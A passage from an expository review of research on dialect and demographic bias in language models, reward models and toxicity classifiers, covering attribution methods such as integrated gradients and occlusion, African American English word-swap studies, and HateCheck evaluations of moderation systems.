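DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.0-mini showed larger gaps in side-by-side ratings when they were told which dialect each tweet was in. Kondapally and colleagues say that this contradicts Hofmann and colleagues, who found that overt stereotypes were more positive than covert ones. But Hofmann's prompts named African Americans, while Kondapally's named the dialect. Training a model not to insult a racial group may not stop it from treating the group's dialect as inferior English.

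In Sap and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, people were more lenient when they knew a tweet's dialect. But their instructions also explained how to treat certain words, which a dialect label alone does not do.

Kondapally's team tried to correct the bias by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 (training it further) on a small set of examples, so that it would give each AAE tweet the score it had originally given the standard English version. The gap shrank for half the traits when the model rated tweets separately. When it rated them side by side, the gap shrank for four traits, including rudeness, and grew for the other eight, including politeness.

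The tweets and their translations limit what these studies can show. The original compilers chose tweets that a statistical model had identified as AAE with 99.9% confidence, so the tweets represent the dialect at its most distinctive. Crowd workers wrote the translations, which may preserve a tweet's meaning but not its tone. If a translator turned "I saw his ass yesterday" into "I saw him yesterday", a difference in rudeness scores would reflect the removal of one word as well as the change in dialect.

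### Reward models

Reward models may partly explain why human feedback leaves dialect bias in place. A reward model scores answers to a prompt, and developers use the scores to train a language model to give better answers. The reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers, much as a toxicity classifier learns from annotators' labels.

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. The researchers used software to translate all the texts into African American English (AAE), then checked how often each model still scored the better answer higher. Accuracy fell in every model, significantly in 12, and the average drop was 4 percentage points. One prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. In standard English, one model scored a refusal higher than an answer that supplied "1234", but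 in AAE it scored the refusal lower.

All 17 models also gave the AAE version of an answer a lower score than the standard English version, with effect sizes from 0.44 to 1.03. Developers who used these scores would train their language models to avoid AAE. But the result depends heavily on the translation software. When Mire and colleagues used 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, mostly from the same collection of tweets, six reward models scored standard English higher, nine scored AAE higher and two showed no significant difference.

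Neither test is decisive. AAE speakers rated part of the software's output as only moderately natural (3 out of 5), so the models may have penalised awkward writing. The human texts were more authentic, but they were mostly tweets with no prompt, and reward models are trained to score answers to prompts. The fall in accuracy is harder to explain as a stylistic preference, because both answers were in AAE, but translation errors could have contributed to it.

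In a further test, the models scored answers in both varieties to prompts written in AAE. All 17 favoured standard English. Mire and colleagues take this as a sign that the technology's implicit persona is a White speaker and listener. Some AAE speakers might still want answers in standard English, since an earlier study cited in the paper found that AAE speakers rated a chatbot as less trustworthy when it used AAE than when it used standard English.

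### The newest tests

None of the dialect studies above tested a model released in 2026. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026), presented in October, covers ten open-weight models but names them only in an online supplement. It applies Hofmann's approach to housing, with 260 of the same AAE tweets and prompts about choosing a tenant, a neighbour or a roommate.

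Negative adjectives were on average 24% more likely after African American English (AAE) than after standard English when the prompt concerned a neighbour, 22% more likely for a roommate and only 3% more likely for a tenant. In the neighbour test, "shady" was 74% more likely after AAE than after standard English. Nine of the ten models showed a bias against AAE in the neighbour test, and all ten did in the roommate test.

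Abdullah and Orji also ran a control in which they replaced the tweets with trivial descriptions, such as a person who likes red and a person who likes blue. The differences between dialects were only modestly larger than the differences between these descriptions. Some opposites also became more likely together, such as "dirty" and "clean" after AAE in the roommate test, though "dirty" rose more. Such tests may therefore partly measure a general change in the model's predictions after unfamiliar text, rather than bias against the writer. Hofmann's main results, which come from older models, may contain some of the same effect.

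The study also included two varieties of English from Nigeria. Negative adjectives were more likely after Nigerian Pidgin than after standard American English, but less likely after Nigerian Standard English, the variety associated with education. If these results hold, a dialect's prestige matters as well as its association with Black speakers. But a language model produced the Nigerian texts, which may not be typical of how Nigerians write, even though two native speakers checked them.

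Writers can be at a disadvantage even when they don't use a stigmatised dialect. *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (2026) reports that six language models gave lower ratings to Japanese texts by non-native writers, although the models weren't told who wrote them. Native Japanese readers did the same. The largest drop for both was in fluency ratings, which is reasonable for a learner's writing. But the models also gave lower ratings for warmth, so they may rate a learner as less friendly because of grammatical mistakes.

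## How the words behind a style judgement are identified

A rudeness rating of 4 out of 5, from a person or a language model, doesn't show which words made the text seem rude. In word-level analysis, researchers look for those words by asking readers to point them out or by calculating how much each word changes a model's output. Hayati and colleagues did both for eight styles (politeness, sentiment, offensiveness, anger, disgust, fear, joy and sadness) and compared the results.

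### Asking readers to highlight words

Hayati and colleagues built the HUMMINGBIRD dataset for this purpose, using 500 texts from four older collections: requests on Stack Exchange and Wikipedia, film reviews, and two sets of tweets. They trained a classifier for each style and used its scores to choose the texts, taking 50 of the most polite, 50 of the most impolite, 50 positive, 50 negative, 100 offensive and 200 emotional ones. The dataset therefore consists of texts that the classifiers scored as clear cases, and ordinary messages may be harder to judge.

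In late 2020, 622 people in the United States, recruited through Prolific, each judged about 20 pairs of a text and a style. For each pair, they decided whether the text had the style and then clicked on the words that gave them this impression. Three people judged each pair, for 12,000 judgements in all.

From the clicks, Hayati and colleagues calculated a human perception score for each word *w*:

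H(w) = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n

Here *n* is the number of annotators, and each *h* is one annotator's mark: 1 if the word is a cue for the style, −1 if it is a cue against it, and 0 if it is neither. If two annotators highlight "lovely" as a polite word and a third leaves it unmarked, the word's score is (1 + 1 + 0) / 3, or about 0.67.

The workers agreed on 73.2% of labels for whole texts, but on only 27.7% of words. The figure for whole texts overstates their agreement because it isn't corrected for chance. Two people who each called a random quarter of the texts fearful would agree 62.5% of the time, and the workers' agreement on fear was 76.1%. Agreement on words ranged from 20.0% for fear to 33.5% for sentiment. The word figures presumably cover only words that at least one worker highlighted, since people leave most words unmarked and would otherwise agree on nearly all of them.

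Some of the disagreement about words is harmless. Two readers may both find "Could you possibly send it by Friday?" polite, though one clicks on "could" and the other on "possibly". But the disagreement makes a word's score depend heavily on which three people saw it. Hayati and colleagues acknowledge a "huge variation" at the level of words and warn that the annotators could be unreliable.

The instructions may also have influenced which words workers marked. Of the three examples given, one highlighted "delicious", another "encouragement" and "help", and the third "boring". Each of these words expresses an attitude on its own, so workers may have learned to look for such words and ignore grammar and word order. A worker who finds "He be walking to school" abrasive has no obvious word to click on, and may not realise that the dialect affected their judgement.

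### Integrated gradients

For the comparison with software, Hayati and colleagues used BERT, a language model that researchers often train further as a classifier. They estimated each word's importance with a version of integrated gradients, a method for many kinds of neural networks that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*.

A neural network represents each word as an embedding, a list of numbers. The gradient is the rate at which the model's output changes when one of those numbers changes slightly. Gradients alone fail to identify the words behind a judgement when the output has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At an input of 2, the gradient is zero, although the output is 1 only because of the input. The same problem arises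 with a comment so full of insults that it scores 0.99, because slightly changing any one word's embedding makes almost no difference to the score.

Integrated gradients avoids this by starting from a baseline, an input that represents the absence of information. It moves from the baseline to the actual text in small steps and averages the gradients along the way. For each input number *i*, the attribution score is

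attributionᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

*F* is the model's output, *x* is the actual input, *x′* is the baseline, and *α* runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. In practice, 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to approximate the integral. *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification* (2019) defines a word's score as the sum of the scores for all the numbers in its embedding.

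Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the scores always add up to the difference between the model's output for the text and its output for the baseline. A two-word example shows how this works. Imagine a classifier that represents each word by a single number, 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent, and calculates rudeness as

F = 0.1 + 0.4 × idiot + 0.4 × you × idiot

"Idiot" is rude by itself, and ruder when it follows "you". The baseline, with neither word, scores 0.1 for rudeness, and "you idiot" scores 0.9. Along the path from the baseline to "you idiot", the numbers representing the two words rise together from 0 to 1. The gradient for "you" is 0.4 × idiot, which averages 0.2 along the path. The gradient for "idiot" is 0.4 + 0.4 × you, which averages 0.6. These averages are the two words' attribution scores, and they add up to 0.8, the rise from 0.1 to 0.9.

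"You" gets a score of 0.2 even though it adds to the rudeness only when "idiot" is there too. The method has divided the effect of the combination equally between the two words, and someone who saw only the scores could not tell that "you" is harmless alone. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that they do not address interactions between inputs. This limitation is serious for style because so much depends on a word's neighbours. For example, an attribution score for "ass" does not show whether the classifier would treat "his ass" differently from "you ass".

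### Deleting a word

Occlusion is a simpler method, in which the analyst deletes a word, runs the model again and measures how far the output falls. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) applied it to words and to individual numbers inside a model. Word deletion requires only the model's outputs, so outsiders can use it on a commercial service that returns only a score.

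The table shows what each method gives for "you idiot".

| Word | Integrated gradients | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|
| "you" | 0.2 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| "idiot" | 0.6 | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 |
| Total | 0.8 | 1.2 |

When two words have an effect in combination, occlusion counts that effect twice, once for each word. It can also miss an effect. If a comment contains two insults and either alone would be enough for a score of 0.9, deleting one of them changes nothing, so both appear unimportant. Li and colleagues also searched for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the model's decision, which avoids this problem but takes more computation.

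Deleting a word, or occlusion, sometimes improved the predictions of sentiment models. One film review praised "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", and a model was better at recognising the praise without "bonehead". Another advised readers to "skip work to see it at the first opportunity", where the misleading word was "skip". The model had learned the usual tone of these words and missed how the sentence used them. A classifier that flags "So proud of this bitch" makes the same kind of mistake, so occlusion can be good for finding reclaimed words that cause false positives.

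Deleting words works less well for studying grammar. If an analyst deletes habitual "be" from "He be walking to school", the result is "He walking to school", which is also African American English (AAE) but means that he is walking there now. If the rudeness score stayed the same, the analyst might conclude that the dialect's grammar had no effect, even though both sentences contain it. Deletion can also produce text unlike anything in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues raise this concern about images, where the output may fall only because the network was not trained on such inputs.

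### The choice of baseline

Integrated gradients does not delete words, but its results depend on which input the analyst chooses to represent the absence of information. A black picture is a natural choice for images, but text has no obvious equivalent. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an all-zero embedding, while admitting that it does not correspond to any valid text. Hayati and colleagues kept their software's default, which was also zero.

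Other researchers fill the baseline with a special token. BERT was trained to predict words hidden by a "mask" token, so this token is a plausible stand-in for missing information. Another option is the "padding" token, which brings short texts up to a standard length. A good baseline should give an output close to zero. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) reports an output of 0.07 for 100 mask tokens and 1.12 for 100 padding tokens. With only ten tokens, the length of a short tweet, the outputs were 0.48 and 0.97, so neither choice was neutral.

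*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) lists eight configurations of integrated gradients for text classifiers, which differ in the baseline, the number of steps and the form of the output. According to *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025), the scores are reliable only with an appropriate baseline. An analyst who reports that a word drives a disparity should therefore check that the result holds with a different baseline.

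Integrated gradients is harder to interpret for the language models that now judge politeness and character than for the BERT classifiers in HUMMINGBIRD. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), models that generate text one token at a time have no trained equivalent of the mask token, and they never learned to treat zeros or padding as missing information.

BERT splits words that are not in its vocabulary into pieces, and Hayati and colleagues gave each word the average score of its pieces. A word whose two pieces score 0.2 and 0.4 gets 0.3, although together the pieces contributed 0.6. This could matter for dialect, because averaging probably understates the influence of slang and nonstandard spellings, which are more likely to be split than common words.

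### Where people and BERT differed

Hayati and colleagues found that, across all the words in the vocabulary, the correlation between human perception scores and BERT's attribution scores was 0.288 for joy and 0.273 for sentiment. For offensiveness it was only 0.088, which means that one set of scores accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the other. In *StyLEx*, Hayati, Park and colleagues (2022) measured agreement again on a held-out part of HUMMINGBIRD and found an average correlation of 0.039.

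The offensiveness classifier was the most accurate of the eight, with an F1 score of 98.0 on its original test data. A classifier can reproduce people's labels almost perfectly and still appear, under integrated gradients, to rely on different words than people do. In one text that both people and BERT labelled polite, people highlighted "understand", "like" and "accept". BERT's score for "accept" also counted towards politeness, but its scores for "understand" and "like" counted against it.

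Random error is probably part of the explanation. When Hayati and colleagues looked only at words that appeared more often, the correlation for offensiveness rose from 0.088 to 0.224. Both scores for a rare word are noisy because they depend on a few clicks and a few attributions, and random noise weakens a correlation. If half the variation in each set of scores were random, a true correlation of 0.5 would show up as 0.25. The attribution method could also be inaccurate. Sundararajan and colleagues say they could not think of an empirical test that separates a model's errors from those of the method used to explain it.

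People and BERT both gave high scores to words that plainly express a style, such as "lovely" and "delightful" for politeness or "excited" for joy. The words that only BERT scored highly included many that describe a topic, such as "scenes" for politeness and "movies", "documentary" and "baseball" for joy. Hayati and colleagues attribute this to the training data. If people in a collection of tweets mostly mention baseball when they are happy, a classifier can use "baseball" as a sign of joy and be right most of the time.

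They then tested how well each set of words predicted a text's style. They ranked one set by human perception score and the other by attribution score, and labelled a text as having a style if it contained at least one top-ranked word. The human list gave better predictions for most styles, although it came from only 500 texts. BERT's list did better for impoliteness, negative sentiment and fear. For fear, its useful words included "facebook" and "theatre", which happened to appear in the test data. Such words help when new texts resemble the old ones, but they are likely to mislead a classifier applied to texts from a different website.

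Hayati and colleagues point out that BERT considers more of the context, while people tend to choose the most obvious words. They do not conclude that BERT is wrong and people are right.

### Agreement with people is not fairness

A classifier's reliance on topic words is a warning sign for discrimination. A classifier that learns from its training data to treat "scenes" as polite could also learn to treat a word that one social group uses often as rude. Hayati and colleagues did not compare groups of writers, so their study cannot show whether this happened.

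Their word lists do contain possible signs that the classifiers had learned to associate social groups with unpleasant styles. "Negro" is among the top words for anger and disgust that BERT scored highly and people did not. "Men" is on the same kind of list for offensiveness, and "white" is on the one for sadness. These could also be accidents, because a word needed to appear only twice to be listed. And for sadness, "negro" is on the opposite list, of words that people scored highly and BERT did not.

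The words that people and BERT agreed on are at least as important. For offensiveness they include "ass" and "bitch", both of which have friendly or grammatical uses that outsiders often misread. The offensive texts in HUMMINGBIRD come from the collection that Davidson's team built in 2017, in which AAE tweets were much more likely than others to be labelled "offensive". If HUMMINGBIRD's workers misread "ass" in the same way, a classifier that matched their highlights perfectly would still penalise AAE speakers. A high correlation between people and a model therefore does not show that the model is fair, though a low one may indicate a problem.

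To link a word to a disparity, an analyst would have to take harmless texts by different groups, find the ones the classifier wrongly flags, and identify the words that caused the errors. The analyst could use HUMMINGBIRD's methods for the last step.

The study's workers filled in a demographic survey, but the paper does not report whether women and men, or Black and White workers, highlighted different words.

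Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023), in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, made this comparison for sentiment and common-sense questions. They recruited 929 people and, after exclusions, analysed the answers of 744, divided equally into six groups by age (younger or older) and race or ethnicity (Black, Latino or White). The annotators chose a label for each text and marked the words that supported it. For the common-sense questions, they were asked to mark a word if they thought removing it would make them less confident, which is a kind of imagined occlusion.

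Jakobsen and colleagues then looked only at texts that all six groups had labelled the same way, and found that the groups still marked different words. In the two sentiment datasets, the words chosen by younger Black annotators overlapped least with those of other groups. The researchers also extracted the most important words from 16 models, using two methods other than integrated gradients. The models' words generally matched those of older and White annotators best. A model that agreed with a group's labels did not necessarily match that group's choice of words.

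However, the differences were small. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap between models and people was 0.29, and the average gap between the best-matched and worst-matched groups was 0.05. Only one person from each group marked each text, and the sentiment datasets had 26 and 48 people per group, so a few unusual annotators could have affected the results. It is also unclear whether the pattern extends to politeness or offence, where norms may differ more.

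### How averaging hides conflict between groups

Even if HUMMINGBIRD's annotators disagreed along group lines, the human perception score could hide it. The table shows five ways three people might mark a word for politeness.

| Marks | H(w) | What the annotators thought |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | Nobody considered the word a cue |
| +1, −1, 0 | 0 | One found it polite, another impolite |
| +1, 0, 0 | 0.33 | One found it polite |
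| +1, +1, −1 | 0.33 | Two found it polite, one impolite |
| +1, +1, 0 | 0.67 | Two found it polite |

A word that provokes opposite reactions can get the same score as a word that nobody noticed. "Sassy" might be one such word, since many Americans use it as a compliment, but the Black bloggers whom Troutman studied regarded it as an insult to a child. If half of a large pool marked the word +1 and the other half −1, its score would be 0, and an analyst looking for words that cause trouble would miss it.

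Averaging annotators' marks for a word also hides a smaller group's objection, much as averaging ratings of whole texts does. If 90% of annotators mark "sassy" +1 and 10% mark it −1, the score is 0.8, the same as if 80% marked it +1 and the rest had no opinion.

For styles without a natural opposite, such as offensiveness, annotators apparently could only highlight a word or leave it unmarked, so disagreement produces a middling score. Suppose half the annotators speak AAE and leave "ass" unmarked, while the other half don't speak it and highlight the word. The word gets 0.5, the same score as if each group had been evenly split.

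Groups of readers seem to react differently to particular words. *Variationist* (Ramponi, Casula and Menini, 2024) presents software that measures how strongly a word is associated with a label, and applies it to a hate speech dataset that records annotators' backgrounds. "Gay" was more strongly associated with the label "hateful" among straight annotators than among gay or bisexual ones. A reclaimed form of the n-word was less strongly associated with that label among Black annotators than among most other groups. A single average across all annotators would hide these differences. However, the example is mainly a demonstration of the software, and the groups may have rated different posts.

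An analyst could calculate separate scores for each group, such as men and women, and look for words on which the scores diverge. HUMMINGBIRD has too few annotators per text to do this for a single text. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos's measure of polarisation needs at least three annotators from a group, and HUMMINGBIRD has only three per text in total. Combining a word's marks from many texts would provide more data, but it would also mix different uses of the word. "Bitch" might be an insult in one tweet and a term of affection in the next, and the workers, who saw each text without its context, could not always tell which. Hayati and colleagues describe their results as the perceptions of "a small number of crowd workers", and recommend that later studies examine how perceived style differs from what the writer intended.

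## Which words account for the disparities, and what they leave unexplained

A researcher can test whether a word causes a flag by swapping it for a milder one and running the classifier again. The method resembles occlusion but leaves a readable sentence. In *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022) used such swaps on tweets in African American English (AAE) to see how far swear words explain the flags, and also checked whether the dialect's grammar contributes.

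### Swapping swear words

Harris and colleagues trained two BERT classifiers, one on the 2017 dataset that Davidson's team built and one on the roughly 50,000 tweets from the 2018 dataset that they could still download. They ran both on 50,000 tweets that Blodgett's dialect model rated as at least 90% likely to be in AAE. To find swear words, they combined a standard list with words from the tweets, then used software to pick milder replacements of similar meaning. "Bitches" became "people", the n-word became "man" and "ass" became "butt". These substitutions produced about 6,000 reworded tweets.

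The table shows how often each classifier gave each label. The "either label" rows add the figures for the two labels, since a tweet can get only one of them.

| Classifier and label | Tweets with swear words | Same tweets, reworded | All 50,000 AAE tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 data, "offensive" | 96.18% | 64.07% | 28.46% |
| 2017 data, "hate" | 2.46% | 1.93% | 0.89% |
| 2017 data, either label | 98.64% | 66.00% | 29.35% |
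| 2018 data, "abusive" | 67.77% | 51.04% | 19.89% |
| 2018 data, "hate" | 27.89% | 5.50% | 5.42% |
| 2018 data, either label | 95.66% | 56.54% | 25.31% |

Almost all the tweets were flagged with their swear words included, but a third or more escaped a flag once those words were left out. The largest change was in the 2018 classifier's use of the "hate" label, which fell by four fifths. Some of those tweets only moved to the milder label "abusive", so the combined rows better reflect a writer's risk of being flagged.

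But the classifiers still flagged most of the reworded tweets. Harris and colleagues conclude that the classifiers treated them much like AAE tweets in general, which is true only of the "hate" label in the 2018 classifier. The labels "offensive" and "abusive" were each more than twice as common among the reworded tweets as among AAE tweets in general.

Imperfect rewording explains part of this. The researchers checked 50 reworded tweets by hand and found that 78% had lost all their swear words and kept their meaning. One of their published examples still contains "shit" inside a hashtag. Even if all of the other 22% kept a swear word and were flagged, the classifiers must also have flagged about 56% (2017 data) and 44% (2018 data) of the successfully reworded tweets. With only 50 tweets checked, the true failure rate could be as high as a third, but the figures would still be about 49% and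 35%.

Their other examples suggest further causes. "Nah you my man bruh", which originally had the n-word in place of "man", is friendly and contains no swear word, but the 2017 classifier still labelled it offensive and the 2018 classifier still labelled it abusive. "Brittany dry butt" kept both labels it had with "ass", perhaps because BERT represents the two words similarly. Tweets with swear words may also be harsher in content than other tweets, so some of the remaining flags could be correct.

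After rewording, the 2017 classifier gave 166 tweets a harsher label, and the 2018 classifier did so for 362, or about 6% of the sample. Most of these tweets went from "offensive" or "abusive" to "hate". A classifier that only added up points for bad words would not do this, so the effect of a swear word must depend partly on the words around it.

### From tweets with swear words to all tweets

The drop of 33 to 39 percentage points applies only to tweets that contained a swear word. If the 6,000 reworded tweets are 12% of the collection, swapping their swear words would lower the share of all tweets flagged from 29% to about 25% for the 2017 classifier, and from 25% to about 21% for the 2018 one. The true effect could be larger, because the software may have failed to reword other tweets with swear words.

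None of these figures is a false positive rate, because nobody labelled the 50,000 tweets for offensiveness. Harris and colleagues argue that few can be hate speech, since they were still available on a moderated platform, but they may include ordinary insults. When the software replaces the insulting word in a real insult, the flag disappears even though it was correct. The swaps can also remove information along with rudeness, as when a tweet about women became "These people don't mean us NO good".

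The study also had no comparison group of tweets in white-aligned English, so it cannot show how much of the *racial* gap comes from swear words. White writers swear too, and replacing their swear words would also remove flags. To measure the words' share, a researcher would have to reword both groups' tweets and calculate

share of the gap due to the words = (gap before − gap after) / gap before

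Suppose the swaps lower the flagging rate from 29% to 25% for AAE and from 12% to 10% for white-aligned English. The gap shrinks from 17 points to 15, so the words account for about 12% of the original gap. If the white-aligned rate also fell by four points, the gap would remain 17 points and the words would account for none of it.

Davidson and colleagues compared the two groups using only tweets that share a particular word. One of their classifiers was trained on a 2016 dataset of tweets labelled "racism", "sexism" or "neither". Among tweets containing the n-word, it labelled 14.7% of AAE users' tweets as sexist and 10.0% of other users'. The n-word does not refer to gender, so something else in the tweets must have caused these labels. "Bitch" is a likely cause, because the classifier labelled about 95% of all tweets containing that word as sexist, and AAE users used it more often. A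 gap that remains after controlling for one taboo word may therefore come from another.

The classifier trained on the 2018 data flagged nearly every tweet containing "bitch", but it labelled 7.4% of AAE users' tweets as "hate", compared with 2.7% of the other users' tweets. The word itself cannot explain this difference, because every tweet in the comparison contained it. The difference would matter on a site that removes hate speech but only hides rude posts.

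### Why the grammar result is weaker than it looks

To test grammar, Harris and colleagues wrote a dictionary of phrases typical of AAE, in four categories, and searched the 50,000 tweets for them. For each category, the table compares the tweets that contain at least one of its phrases with the whole collection.

| Tweets | Number | "Offensive" (2017 data) | "Abusive" (2018 data) |
|---|---|---|---|
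| All AAE tweets | 50,000 | 28.5% | 19.9% |
| Auxiliary verbs ("we was", "finna") | 4,169 | 28.3% | 20.7% |
| Aspectual markers (habitual "be") | 1,211 | 27.9% | 21.5% |
| Preverbal markers ("ain't") | 1,893 | 28.7% | 21.7% |
| Syntax (multiple negation) | 138 | 25.4% | 20.3% |

The differences were tiny. They were also tiny among the reworded tweets, except in the syntax category, which had only 33 such tweets. The researchers conclude that each of these four categories, on its own, has little to do with how the classifiers label a tweet.

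However, Blodgett's model had classified every tweet in the comparison as AAE. The result shows that a tweet with habitual "be" is no more likely to be flagged than another AAE tweet, which may contain slang, spellings or grammar that the dictionary lacks. It does not show that "he be working out" is no more likely to be flagged than "he usually works out". Testing that would require changing only the grammar of a sentence, and Harris and colleagues recommend such a comparison with standard English for future work.

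The dictionary is also a rough measure. It includes "wanna" and "gonna", which Americans of every background use, and a few entries that combine a grammatical feature with a taboo word, such as "bitches be". Together the four categories match fewer than 15% of the tweets.

The finding should not be extended to other kinds of software either. Dorn's regressions linked emotion models' anger labels to grammatical features as well as profanity, and Hofmann's team found that habitual "be" alone was enough to produce negative associations in language models. Toxicity classifiers may really differ, because their training labels depend so heavily on taboo words, or it may be that Harris's test could not isolate the effect of grammar.

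### Words that men and women read differently

Harris and colleagues chose the words they suspected in advance. Aljanaideh (2026), in *Gender and Politeness Perception*, instead searched for words on which groups of readers disagree, using the politeness ratings of office emails in POPQUORN. On average, men rated the emails 3.33 out of 5 and women 3.30. Because similar averages can hide disagreement, Aljanaideh compared the full distributions of ratings using the Earth Mover's Distance.

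The name comes from thinking of one distribution as piles of earth and asking how much work it would take to turn them into the other. Moving all the earth by one point on the scale counts as 1. To calculate the distance, start at the lowest rating and keep a running total of the difference between the two groups:

Eᵢ = Eᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − yᵢ, with E₀ = 0

distance = |E₁| + |E₂| + |E₃| + |E₄| + |E₅|

Here *xᵢ* is the share of women who chose rating *i*, and *yᵢ* is the share of men who did. For example, half of the women might find an email very rude and half very polite, while all the men give it a 3.

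| Rating | Women | Men | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Without their minus signs, the running totals add up to 2, which is the number of points each woman's rating would have to move to match the men's. Both groups average exactly 3, so comparing their averages would show no difference.

Aljanaideh calculated this distance for the emails containing a given word. He also separated different uses of the same word. BERT gives a word a different embedding each time it occurs, depending on the words around it, and a standard algorithm can sort these embeddings into clusters. One cluster for "thank", for example, contained informal uses such as "Thank goodness!" This partly solves a problem with HUMMINGBIRD's word scores, which combine all the uses of a word.

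Women gave higher ratings than men to emails with "whom" (as in "To whom it may concern") or "attention" (as in bringing something to someone's attention). Men gave higher ratings to emails with romantic uses of "love" or words from the informal "thank" cluster. For "nice", men's ratings were mostly in the middle of the scale and women's were mostly at the two ends, much like the imaginary email above. Men and women differed much less on 21 cues from earlier politeness research, such as expressions of gratitude and direct questions.

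Many of the highest-ranked words seemed related to formality, so Aljanaideh asked GPT-4 to rate how formal each email was. Its scores correlated with women's politeness ratings at 0.47 and with men's at 0.40. Formality therefore accounts for about 22% of the variation in women's average ratings and 16% in men's. The difference is statistically significant but modest, and it relies on one language model's formality scores.

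The results for individual words call for more caution. As with the language models' errors on POPQUORN, random variation inflates the distance, most of all for words with few ratings. A search through thousands of words and clusters will find some large distances even if men and women have identical standards. Aljanaideh tested the method on held-back emails by predicting whether men and women would disagree strongly or hardly at all. Predictions from the clusters were right 62.0% of the time, compared with 58.3% for single words and about 50% for guessing. The method seems to detect real differences between men's and women's judgements, but it does not reliably predict which emails they will disagree about.

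These are also differences between readers, which do not by themselves harm any group of writers. The study did not look at who wrote the emails. The differences would matter for discrimination if a company trained a tone checker mainly on one sex's ratings and some group of writers tended to use the style that sex marks down. A checker that followed women's ratings more closely would penalise informal emails a little more, but whether this would affect, say, younger employees or AAE speakers is unknown.

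### One word with opposite functions

A list of words that trigger flags is of limited use if the same word appears in both attacks and harmless remarks. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) checks for this problem with 29 tests made up of short statements. Eleven of the tests contain harmless statements that resemble hateful ones. For example, "queer" appears both in the attack "That's only natural for a queer like you" and in the harmless statement "We fought hard for queer rights".

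The researchers tested two commercial services, Perspective and SiftNinja, and BERT classifiers trained on the 2017 and 2018 datasets. The table shows the percentage of statements each system judged correctly.

| Type of statement | BERT, 2017 data | BERT, 2018 data | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful, with a slur | 60.4 | 41.0 | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Harmless, with a reclaimed slur | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |
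| Hateful, with profanity | 82.9 | 72.9 | 100.0 | 1.4 |
| Harmless, with profanity | 99.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| Harmless, quoting hate to condemn it | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |

All the systems except SiftNinja, which missed nearly all the hate, could tell "fuck" in an exclamation from "fuck" in an attack on a group, so sensitivity to a rude word need not lead to false flags. But every system misclassified most harmless uses of slurs, possibly because the training data contained many harmless uses of "fuck" and few reclaimed slurs, or few that annotators had recognised as reclaimed.

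The results also varied by word. Perspective correctly classified 73% of the harmless uses of "bitch" but none of the reclaimed uses of the n-word. The BERT classifier trained on the 2017 data got 89.5% of the reclaimed n-word statements right, possibly without being able to recognise a friendly use. Röttger and colleagues had merged that dataset's "offensive" label with its harmless one, because their test concerns only hate, so the classifier may have learned just that tweets with the word are usually offensive rather than hateful.

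At least four out of five annotators agreed with the intended label for every statement in the final set, whereas community members barely agreed on the reclaimed slurs in the posts that *Policy Over Purpose* audited. The annotators needed no information about a statement's author, so the systems' errors came from misreading the text. However, the test dates from 2020 and early 2021, and the researchers wrote the statements themselves, so the percentages do not predict error rates on real posts.

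*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, a newer comparison, used the same statements. It tested five openly available systems in eleven languages: a list of offensive words, a toxicity classifier and three "guard models", which are language models trained for moderation. Two of its three authors work for Tuteliq, a company that develops software to detect harmful behaviour, and the third advises it. All three therefore have an interest in showing that word-based moderation fails, though they did not test Tuteliq's own products and released their data and code.

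The paper measured how well each system separated harmless statements that resemble hate from hateful statements that contain no slur, profanity or explicit insult, such as the claim that a group belongs in a zoo. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. The table gives the results for English.

| System | Score in English |
|---|---|
| Word list | 0.43 |
| Toxicity classifier | 0.52 |
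| Qwen3Guard, small version | 0.73 |
| Qwen3Guard, larger version | 0.84 |
| PolyGuard | 0.87 |
| Individual human annotators | 0.99 |

The word list did worse than chance because it flagged 53% of the harmless statements and only 39% of the hateful ones. Across all languages, 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language did reliably worse than native speakers. Three of the four exceptions were in French, where the annotators had called more than half of the harmless statements hateful.

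The paper concludes that all five systems still decide largely on the surface form of a text. For the guard models, the results do not support so strong a conclusion. Vocabulary suggests the wrong label for these statements, so a system that relied mainly on offensive words could hardly score 0.87. In Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin script, the guard models scored between 0.54 and 0.59, perhaps because they understand those texts poorly. The authors also acknowledge that developers built the guard models to judge requests to chatbots under a broad safety policy, which is a different task.

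The results also provide little evidence about reclaimed slurs outside English. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which supplied the statements in the other ten languages, leaves out reclaimed slurs because most of those languages have no direct equivalents. In English, the small version of Qwen3Guard flagged 52% of the statements with reclaimed slurs, which is still poor for statements that people found easy.

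### When the text does not contain the answer

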